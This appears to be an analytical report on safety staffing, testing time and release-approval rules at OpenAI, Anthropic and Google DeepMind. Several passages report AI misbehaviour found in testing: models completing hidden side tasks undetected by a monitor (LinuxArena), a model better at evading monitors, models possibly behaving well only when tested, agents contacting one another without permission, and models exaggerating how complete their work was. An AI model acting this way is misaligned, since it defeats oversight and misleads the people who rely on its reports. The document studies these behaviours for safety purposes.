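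Kolter also said which teams this covers:

- safety systems, which works on guardrails and evaluations;
- preparedness, which deals with the company's framework for severe risks;
- alignment, which helps to train models in line with human values;
- model policy, which writes the model spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave;
- other teams that carry out investigations.

Kolter's figure is better evidence than a columnist's estimate because he has reason to know, was testifying in court and listed what the number includes. But it is a round number from a director of a company that was defending its record, and nobody has published a breakdown by team. The number covers all three jobs called safety, from long-term alignment research to abuse investigations, so the number of people who test a new model before launch must be well below 200.

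In August 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) and that only about 16 were left. His count is much narrower than Kolter's 200, which also includes people who write policies and investigate abuse, so the two figures don't show that OpenAI's safety staff grew twelvefold in under two years. Kokotajlo's own figures do show a decline, since he counted the same kind of work before and after the departures, though he is a critic of the company and was estimating from outside.

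Reorganisations can also distort a count. Kolter listed preparedness as its own team in May. By August its subjects had separate leads within existing teams, and Constantin writes that nobody appears to have lost a job. A count by team name would have shown a cut in preparedness staff that summer, even though the number of people assessing catastrophic risks might not have changed.

### One company, four shares

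OpenAI's numbers are just good enough for a worked example. The share of safety staff is a simple fraction,

share = safety staff ÷ comparison group,

and both parts are open to argument. A broad definition of safety staff gives Kolter's 200. For a narrow one, covering only long-term alignment research, no current figure exists, so suppose it is 50. The comparison group can be all 4,000 employees or only the researchers. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of researchers either, so suppose there are 1,000.

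| Safety staff | Share of 4,000 employees | Share of 1,000 researchers (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow: 50 alignment researchers (assumed) | 1.25% | 5% |
| Broad: 200 in all safety teams | 5% | 20% |

The largest share is sixteen times the smallest, although the company is the same in every cell. A critic could say that barely one employee in a hundred works on the long-term problem. The company could answer that it has one safety employee for every five researchers. Two people could also both say "5%" and mean different things. (The two 5% cells match only because both assumptions were a quarter.)

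The 20% figure is the least defensible of the four because its numerator includes people its denominator leaves out. Some of the 200 are investigators and policy writers, who would not count among the 1,000 researchers. If 50 of the 200 are not researchers, the correct share is 150 out of 1,000, or 15%.

The best comparison group depends on the question. Safety staff as a share of researchers gives some indication of how a company divides its scientific effort between making models more capable and making them safer. Their share of all employees also depends on how many salespeople, lawyers and recruiters the company has. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post, reports that OpenAI planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If the safety staff stayed at 200, their share would fall from 5% to 2.5%. To keep it at 5%, OpenAI would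 have to hire another 200 safety staff in less than a year, and experienced people are hard to find.

The 5% figure may be slightly too high, because the headcount of 4,000 dates from February and Kolter's figure of 200 dates from May, and the company was growing in between.

### Job postings and published research

Companies keep their staff lists private, so outsiders have tried to use public information instead. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) categorizes the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 7% of open roles at OpenAI and 12% at Anthropic. Sales and related work made up 28% at OpenAI and 31% at Anthropic, up from 18% and 17% a year earlier.

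OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3% of its list, which implies about 700 openings in all, including about 50 in research and nearly 200 in sales. OpenAI was therefore trying to hire about four salespeople for each researcher, and safety is only part of research. As the worked example also suggests, a falling share of safety staff may mostly reflect a growing sales force.

Denain and Hutcheson caution that a posting shows only a job that a company wants to fill. A team with 20 openings may be large and growing or may not exist yet, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none. Openings are therefore not a sound guide to existing staff. For example, if 7% of OpenAI's 4,000 employees were researchers, there would be only 280, and the 200 safety staff would equal 71% of that number.

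Their categories don't include one for safety, and many safety jobs would not look like research anyway. In July, for example, Anthropic was advertising for analysts to work on nuclear, chemical and biological harm (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*). These analysts do safety work by helping to stop Claude from assisting with weapons, but someone counting research posts might miss them.

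Job lists also show why the share of staff who work on safety can't easily be compared between companies. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google does the selling. If it had as many safety staff and researchers as OpenAI, its safety share would be higher, because its headcount wouldn't include the salespeople.

An outsider can also read a company's safety agenda and papers, work out which teams work on safety full-time and estimate how big they are. This method suits long-term research, which staff usually want to publish, and it can be repeated every year. It tends to undercount staff because it misses new teams, people whose results stay confidential and the many employees who work on safety some of the time. It is worst at finding the people who matter most before a release, since much of their work goes into a system card under the company's name or into filters that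 nobody writes a paper about.

Counting papers instead of people avoids some of the guesswork, but the counts also reflect how each company publishes its work. Google DeepMind lists research papers in an index, while OpenAI and Anthropic select what to put on their blogs. A company that publicizes more of its safety work will therefore appear to do more of it.

### What a headcount leaves out

Even an accurate count of safety staff would miss the safety work done by people on other teams. If 50 product engineers each spent one day a week on misuse filters, they would do the work of ten full-time people, but the Future of Life Institute's method would count none of them because it assigns everyone to their main team. A staff count can also overstate safety work. Anthropic's alignment researchers, for example, spend part of their time making Claude a pleasant and useful assistant, which customers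 would pay for even if nobody worried about safety.

A headcount also gives a newcomer and a department head equal weight. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists four recent departures from OpenAI: Heidecke; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist and former head of mission alignment; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. If all four were among Kolter's 200, their departure would reduce the count by 2%. Four junior hires would bring it back to 200, but they would lack the experience Heidecke had gained since joining in 2021 in model alignment, training rewards and tests for dangerous capabilities. A new head may bring a fresh perspective, but the first few launches will be harder without that experience.

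Staff counts also don't show whether a safety team has authority, which NASA's safety staff lacked. Five people who can hold back a model may protect the public better than fifty who can only give advice.

Computing power is easier to measure than staff, and one estimate of the share used for safety is now available. Safety researchers need a lot of computing power to run tests, train experimental models and operate monitors. OpenAI's simulation of its own coding tasks, for example, depended far more on computers than on people. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report how they divide their computing power. The company estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety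 Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

The 6% has the advantage of coming from Anthropic, since no outsider could have measured it. But it covers only one week, and a big training run that week would lower the safety share. Anthropic also decides which work counts as safety. The 6% can't be compared directly with Olson's 3.4%, because it leaves out the computers that serve customers, whereas Olson's total includes the salespeople. If Anthropic repeats the measurement with the same definition, the trend will be more informative than the first value. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

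AI agents make headcounts even harder to interpret. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. If safety staff use agents as heavily as their colleagues, 85 people in 2026 can run many more tests than 85 people could in 2024.

But the agents also produce more work that somebody should check. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote, and concluded that human attention has become the bottleneck. They studied Anthropic's workforce in general, not its safety teams in particular. The problem is probably worse for safety staff. Product engineers can often tell from a crash or a failed test that an agent's code is wrong, while a safety tester may be looking for a model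 that behaves well only when it notices it is being tested. More agents therefore don't fully substitute for more people, at least in reading strange transcripts and deciding whether they matter.

Finally, staff counts mean little unless the workload is also known. If a company halves the time between models but keeps the same number of safety staff, they have half as many working days to spend on each model.

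## Release records: how fast models ship and how long they are tested

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new flagship model ten or eleven weeks after the previous one, and Google's gap was shorter. The gap between launches does not show how long a model was tested, because staff can start work on it before the previous one ships.

### The 2026 calendar

| Company | Flagship | Date | Days since the previous flagship listed |
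|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | 63 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 84 (since GPT-5.2) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 182, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 in between |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |
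| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | about 16 on average, over four models |

The gaps between Anthropic's releases average 72 days. The April date is the date of the Mythos Preview system card, and METR (2026) published its summary of tests on Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November, 49 weekdays after Fable 5.1. The average slightly overstates the time between releases because it leaves out the Opus models. In its September card, Anthropic describes Claude Opus 5 as its previous frontier model, so staff had at least one more strong model to test that year.

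OpenAI's 182-day gap is misleading for the same reason. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and GPT-5.4 followed on 5 March, according to a news item titled *GPT-5.4 System Card*. Two more versions came out before GPT-6 Astra, so the average gap over that half-year was about 61 days. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) dates the next flagship to 17 November.

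*Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's new model a day later. It was the fourth Gemini 4 model in seven weeks (杨, *奇袭GPT-6.2！谷歌迄今最强Gemini登场，7周内第四发，RSI时代真来了*, 2026). Four launches in 49 days leave three gaps averaging about 16 days. Google must have either tested each model in roughly two weeks or tested several at once.

Some releases happen in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model went first to a limited set of organisations and reached paying ChatGPT users over the following days. A staged release gives safety staff a little more time to catch a fault while few people have the model.

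Three companies launched flagships within ten days in November, and two had done so within three days in September. The race models predict this kind of bunching, as well as shorter tests when rivals are close. The bunching could be partly chance, since launches will often coincide when each company has one every ten weeks. Checking whether close rivals run shorter tests would require knowing how long each company tested.

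Dates can put an upper limit on how many days a company had to test a model, but they don't show how many people did the testing, which tests they ran, or whether anyone looked closely at strange results. Twenty people can put in as many hours in two weeks as five people can in eight. A month of rerunning easy tests may also be less useful than a day of work with a good virologist.

### The smaller launches

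Flagship dates also understate the workload, because companies release cheaper versions, specialised models and new products built on the same model. OpenAI publishes safety documents for many of these, so its records for the autumn give a fuller picture:

| Date | Model or product | Safety document | Days since the previous document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Full system card | – |
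| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card | 19 |
| 29 September | Dots, always-on agents | Appendix to the Astra card | 7 |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, updated | Separate update | 8 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card | 19 |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6, for life sciences | Addendum | 4 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Full system card | 18 |

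OpenAI therefore had something new to assess every 12 or 13 days on average, although its flagships were 75 days apart. The short documents report real testing. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), prompt injection, health advice and several alignment tests for Terra. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers eight biological and chemical tests, which suits a model aimed at biologists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) repeats much of the original testing for an update to models that were about two weeks old.

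Dividing the year by the number of flagship models overestimates how much time OpenAI's roughly 200 safety staff have for each launch, because it leaves out the cheaper models. The number of launches doesn't prove that staff were overstretched, since teams can work in parallel and a cheaper model may need less attention than a flagship.

### From months to days

Complaints about rushed testing predate this year. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI's staff had squeezed the catastrophic-risk tests for GPT-4o into a single week before its launch that May. Some employees said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but had not been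 the best way to do them.

In April 2025, staff and outside testers told the Financial Times that they now had days to examine new OpenAI models, down from months. Testers had six months for GPT-4, and one said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI said automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

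Both newspapers relied largely on unnamed sources, and unhappy employees are more likely to call a reporter than satisfied ones. But OpenAI didn't deny that testing had become shorter. It disputed whether shorter testing was worse, and the two-month discovery weakens its argument. People exploring a model for weeks may find dangers that nobody thought to include in automated tests.

### How long testing took in 2026

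Dates in the 2026 documents allow rough limits to be set on how long models could be tested. Mythos 5.1 has a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the last month its training material covers, so Anthropic cannot have finished the model before then. Anthropic released it on 1 September, which left at most three months for tests on the finished model, less the time taken by the remaining training.

METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and wrote its observations on 23 September, 47 days before the model's launch and 22 days after the launch of Fable 5.1. Testing of one model therefore began while the previous one was still new to customers. This overlap partly counters the claim that a ten-week cycle is too short, since a model can spend much of the cycle in testing. It also means that some of the same people may be watching for abuse of one model while they examine the next.

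OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before GPT-6 Astra was released, describes a new wave of red-teaming as still under way. But OpenAI had earlier delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its protections.

The testing periods of 2026 therefore look longer than GPT-4o's one week and shorter than GPT-4's six months. They are hard to compare with either, because "testing" can mean the first look at an early snapshot or only the last checks on the finished model. Outside testers get less time. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days.

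### What was unfinished at launch

The work a company had not done when testing time ran out is a better sign of time pressure than the number of days it had. Companies now disclose some of this unfinished work.

By default, Anthropic tested the final version of its September model, but people in the red-teaming and uplift trials for biological and chemical weapons generally used an earlier version without safeguards. This was reasonable because the final model refuses many dangerous requests, so testers would have measured refusals. But the version without safeguards seems to have had somewhat more pronounced weaknesses, such as presenting guesses as firm figures. Anthropic wrote that this modestly reduced its confidence in the results and that it was working on a fix.

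Speed had a more direct effect on the alignment evidence. Anthropic's argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe rests partly on watching them work inside the company. When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 in August, the model had been used less internally than its predecessor had, so the evidence was "somewhat lower" in strength. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly change its overall confidence. Even so, this is the clearest statement from a developer that the evidence for a newer model was weaker because the model was newer, and the same limitation would apply to every model in a rapid series of releases.

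When OpenAI launched Astra, it was still developing tests of how agents find and contact one another without permission. It had begun this work after the Hugging Face break-in and had some results for Astra. None of the tests covered agents that work for the same user in the same coding tool, although staff had noticed such agents communicating during internal testing.

### Late cards, and cards that change

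In 2025, some models launched without a published safety document. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, calling it experimental, and published a model card about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published its model card on 20 August. Customers used both models for weeks before they could read what the developer had tested. Google's experimental label made little practical difference, because people with access could still misuse the model.

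Since January 2026, California law has required frontier developers to publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic published the system cards for their September and November flagship models on launch day.

A card published on time may still change. OpenAI revised the Astra card six days after launch to explain which alignment tests it had built after training and to warn that a test without failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It also removed a chart it considered confusing. On 22 September, it corrected the health scores, noted that it had updated some alignment tests, and added new results for Astra in an appendix. Anyone who used the card in the first week to decide whether to give Astra access to their files read a less cautious account of the same evidence.

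Correcting a card openly, with a dated change log, is better than leaving the mistake in. But the edits suggest that the writing was not quite finished at launch.

Outside readers also have trouble keeping up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews these cards at length, finished his review of Anthropic's November card on the 11th and his review of OpenAI's on the 21st. In the first, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he said that after so many cards he concentrates on what is new. That is sensible, but it means fewer people check the parts a company has copied from earlier cards.

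### What a safety team can reuse

Some safety work takes a lot of effort the first time but little to repeat. Since 2018, Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, has given 57 people a test in which they study a set of RNA sequences and then design better ones. Anthropic can now compare each new model with the same 57 people, and a model needs only eight attempts of up to two hours each. Similarly, once somebody has discovered a jailbreak, software can run it against new models with little extra effort.

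Companies also reuse earlier safety arguments. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic took the safety case from its August risk report and listed which claims had become weaker or stronger. The company may skip uplift trials for a model that does not advance the frontier because it considers the result unlikely to change its assessment. OpenAI described its approach to GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two models before it.

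This is reasonable as long as the new model really is a small step. But even when a company can reuse a test, it may need to run it again on the new model. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, up from 59% for its predecessor. Eleven weeks later, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well, and OpenAI had to change which high-risk requests the models would refuse (Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Staff would have missed the decline if they had reused the old score, assuming the successor was at least as robust.

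### The work that grows

Building new tests takes up a growing share of the effort because models keep saturating the old ones, which means the best models score so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them or show how capable they are. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI also worried about contamination, the possibility that the answers were in the model's training data. Its staff therefore built a replacement from 20 serious flaws in a browser component, all made public between June and August. They cannot have finished it before August, and the model was released on 3 September.

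Anthropic has had the same problem with its automated tests of AI research skills. Recent models beat the best human scores on many of these tests, so Anthropic did not run the tests on Mythos 5.1 and relied more on its own staff's experience with the model. In June, Mythos 5 did so well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks that METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without first writing harder tasks.

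Replacement tests often take more work than the originals. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several tests he had not seen before. In one, the model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. To ensure the answers were not in the training data, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics. Each result stops being useful for this test once the academic publishes it, so someone will have to collect more.

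Trials with human experts hardly get faster. In one exercise for Mythos 5.1, five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Independent experts graded the plans and could not reliably tell the plant specialists' work from that of the general microbiologists, which suggests that the model had largely made up for the microbiologists' lack of plant expertise. No automated exam would have shown this so directly. But the exercise needed a dozen or more qualified people to be free in the same few weeks, and a faster release schedule does not make more of them available.

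### Can AI do the checking?

NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for its products, including reviews of changes to Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, human reviewers had to approve changes. Under the plan, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep people reviewing new and complex issues.

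Sorting easy cases from hard ones is a sensible use of scarce reviewers. The weak point is the questionnaire, because whether a human reviews the product depends on answers from the people who want to launch it. Even an engineer acting in good faith can leave out a risk they haven't thought of.

Frontier developers use AI for narrower jobs, which are easier to justify. At OpenAI, one model attacks another to find jailbreaks and prompt injections, on a scale people could not match by hand, and staff then train the target on what the attacker found. Astra withstood 99.79% of the company's indirect prompt-injection tests, compared with 96.23% for its predecessor. To check that Astra had learned more than the attacker's habits, OpenAI used a second attacker, kept out of training, to write half the prompts in its fixed set of jailbreak tests.

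Such tools can make a small staff more productive. When Anthropic surveyed its technical staff about Mythos Preview, they estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. But Anthropic estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, and METR suspects that the staff's estimate was too high.

A simple calculation shows how both could be true, and why it matters for safety teams. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the job takes

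(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*

of the original time. Suppose that testing a model takes a team 30 days, and that AI speeds up 20 of those days fourfold. The 20 days become 5, the other 10 stay as they are, and the whole job takes 15 days. That is half the time, even though most of the work got four times faster. If the automated part became instant, the team would still need 10 days.

Now suppose the company uses the same AI to launch twice as many models. The team is back to 30 days of work over the same period, but the hardest part of the job, which is expert trials, odd transcripts and judgement calls, now takes 20 of those days instead of 10.

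That is the main objection to the idea that AI will let small safety teams keep up, and there is some evidence for it from the models themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first externally released OpenAI model to reach the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement, so it also helps the people building its successors. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also found that it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests.

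Anthropic has directly measured how often its models can evade a monitor. In a test called LinuxArena, a model tries to complete a hidden side task without a monitoring model noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded 15% of the time against the monitor Anthropic was using in the spring. Anthropic has since upgraded the monitor, but Mythos 5.1 evaded the stronger one 22% of the time without extended reasoning and 13.9% of the time with it. So despite the better monitor, the success rate rose in one setting and stayed about the same in the other. Without the upgrade, the rates would presumably have been higher.

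How much of the remaining human work AI can take over depends on its judgement, but the evidence on that is less encouraging. Mythos 5.1 did better than public models across the tasks METR gave it, but it stayed below expert level on the two that required the most judgement, an open-ended research project and a set of conceptual arguments. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression. In June, Mythos 5 had made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to put first in an open-ended research task. Anthropic's researchers noticed related faults in Mythos 5.1, which often stated easily checked guesses as facts and exaggerated how complete its work was.

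METR did not test how well the models do safety work, and a model that performs worse than an expert can still save that expert a lot of time. But a safety team that uses a model to grade itself or another model needs people to check a sample of the grades, and to repeat the check for each new grading model.

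## Company rules: who can stop a release

After staff have finished testing a model at OpenAI, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive names, decides whether the results are good enough for a launch. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares this decision with one other member of staff. The companies also differ in what their boards see and can undo, and in who may rewrite the rules.

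OpenAI and Anthropic set out who can stop a release in their safety frameworks. OpenAI judged GPT-6 Astra under version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also publish frameworks, and companies borrow from one another. For example, OpenAI drew on Meta's framework in choosing its criteria for which dangers to track.

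### What crossing a threshold sets off

OpenAI's framework covers only severe harm, which means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The company tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for instance by giving a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. A model that reaches the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for instance by enabling an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones.

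OpenAI must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it must also have them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

OpenAI has a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its bar for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It also covers harmful manipulation, although OpenAI had earlier dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework because it didn't fit the definition of severe harm. If the remaining risk is too high under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI has to add safeguards before it deploys the model.

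The table compares the decision rules in the two companies' main frameworks. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who measures? | Company staff, starting with automated tests. Outside testers join if OpenAI thinks a launch needs deeper testing and they are available | The company's own experts, who also draft its risk reports, with outside tests where appropriate |
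| Who recommends? | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members company leadership appoints for one year at a time | No standing group. Criticism from staff goes to the decision-makers along with the draft report |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule? | The board | Nobody has a stated power to reverse an ordinary decision. The board and the Trust must approve a risk report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that rivals already pose |
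| What does the board see? | Its Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports | Each risk report, the decision and the internal criticism, soon after approval |
| Do the rules cover internal deployment? | Yes, for important agents that substantially advance the frontier and for models at Critical. Large-scale internal use of a model at High in cybersecurity also requires safeguards | Yes, for models that significantly raise the risk of sabotage or automated AI research. The published analysis can come up to 30 days after the company recognises the risk |
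| Who changes the rules? | Company leadership, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |

The last row matters because a chief executive who finds a rule inconvenient can try to change it instead of breaking it. At Anthropic, this takes a board vote. OpenAI's leadership can make the change itself, although the board could step in afterwards.

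### One model through OpenAI's rules

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that might be its first to reach High in biology. Staff run the automated tests on a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools and settings they have, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI set in advance to signal that a model may have reached High. The model scores above the threshold on two tests. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of leaders from different parts of the company.

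The group can accept that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a "deep dive", such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It asks for the deep dive, the experts confirm the result, and the group concludes that the model has reached the High level.

Staff now write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways someone could use the model to cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. If red-teamers were still finding a new way around the misuse filter every few days, the group might decide that the safeguards aren't good enough and recommend releasing the model only to vetted biologists until the filter improves. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as it can, so the group would normally propose such a restriction before proposing a long delay.

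The recommendation goes to the chief executive, who can follow it or accept the extra risk and release the model to everybody. OpenAI also specifies that leadership can decide without waiting for the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster" a launch.

The remaining check is the board, which can reverse the decision. Its Safety and Security Committee can ask for the reports and review the decision. But the framework doesn't require leadership to tell the committee that it has rejected a recommendation, or to wait for the committee's answer before launching. If the directors find out a week after launch, they can have the model withdrawn, but they can't undo the help it has already given users.

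In this example, the public might never learn that the chief executive had overruled the group. OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasoning for major releases, but it doesn't promise to publish the group's recommendation, so customers would read only the chief executive's side of the argument. Employees could find out by requesting a summary of the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

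Letting one person decide makes sense because that person can weigh the benefits of a release against its risks, while a group that looks only at the risks has little reason ever to approve it. It also makes clear whom to blame if the decision turns out badly. But OpenAI's group can only advise, unlike the technical authority that the Columbia investigators wanted for NASA, and its members rely on the leadership they advise for reappointment.

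The standard is also loose, because the group has to judge whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and OpenAI gives no number for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of version 2, welcomes the framework's attention to misaligned models inside the company but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance.

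### Anthropic's officer and its Trust

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide together whether to develop or deploy a model, so the officer should in practice have a veto. The officer also interprets the company's scaling policy, reviews major contracts, checks that the safety work has enough resources and receives reports of violations.

The strength of that veto is unclear because Anthropic's policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the two and no rule on who can remove the officer. The officer is a member of staff and so presumably works for the chief executive. The same person also applies the policy, interprets it and hears complaints about it, which are roles that an auditor would want to separate. Anthropic partly addresses this by sending complaints about the officer to at least one member of the board.

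The Trust gets regular briefings and sees every risk report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has also allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a report and to approve the reviewers. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They see the report with almost nothing blacked out, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. The Trust can ask for a public review, which could embarrass the company, but a review would not stop a model from going on sale in the meantime.

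OpenAI's board has explicit power to reverse a release decision but may not see the evidence in time. Anthropic's board and Trust are sure to get the evidence, but the company's policy doesn't explicitly allow them to reverse an ordinary decision. This difference may shrink in an emergency, because a board can usually replace the chief executive, but directors will seldom want to take such a drastic step to delay a launch by two weeks.

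The timing of the reports weakens them as a check on releases. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months but has been launching flagship models more often, so a report can easily cover two launches. Anthropic also publishes a separate risk analysis if a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, but the company again decides whether a model meets that standard.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

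*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recounts that in the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

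Anthropic had already loosened several details by then, and in February 2026 it gave up the main promise:

| Date | What Anthropic changed | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | It extended the maximum time between full rounds of tests from three months to six | Three months pushed staff to test often instead of improving the tests |
| March 2025 | It stopped promising to define the tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups |
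| May 2025 | It excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its security standard had to stop | Few employees could steal a model, so the effect on risk was small |
| February 2026 | It stopped promising to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did | A pause by one careful company could leave careless ones to set the pace |
| July 2026 | It required full risk reports to go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | Some details were too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company |

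The changes to the promise itself all gave Anthropic more room to continue, though each reason is sensible. Some other changes made the policy stricter. Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, and the Trust gained new powers after the big rewrite.

Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For weapons, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. For AI that can automate research, its plan includes ambitious security projects, monitoring of all its important AI development work and regular tests of how its models behave. Under the industry recommendations, which go further, a developer should make a strong argument that even an attacker backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic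 calls this its "north star" but says it cannot commit to it alone.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The main justification, given in the policy itself, is that catastrophic risk depends on all developers, so if one stops while the others carry on with weak protections, the world could end up less safe. The careful company would also lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen".

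Gan's model supports part of this argument, since restraint by a single lab has only a weak effect there. But that effect is still beneficial. To show that a pause would do harm, Anthropic would also have to show that its presence at the front of the race does more to improve safety than to speed up the race. That may be true, but every developer can make the same claim about itself, and they can't all be more careful than the others.

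GovAI worries that other companies will follow Anthropic and weaken their own promises, but it also sees a case for being honest about the constraints a company faces. If Anthropic would have broken the old promise under pressure, a weaker promise that it will keep is more useful to outsiders who rely on it. But even a promise that might not be kept can restrain a company, because breaking it in public is embarrassing. Rewriting the promise in advance removes most of that embarrassment.

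### Rules that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that appear to be doubling the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

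Suppose Anthropic, an equally careful lab, and a lab with hardly any safeguards were all about to finish a model of this kind. Neither promise would stop Anthropic from going ahead, because the first applies only if Anthropic is clearly in the lead and the second doesn't apply if a competitor is careless. If the careless lab dropped out, Anthropic would have to match the careful one or wait.

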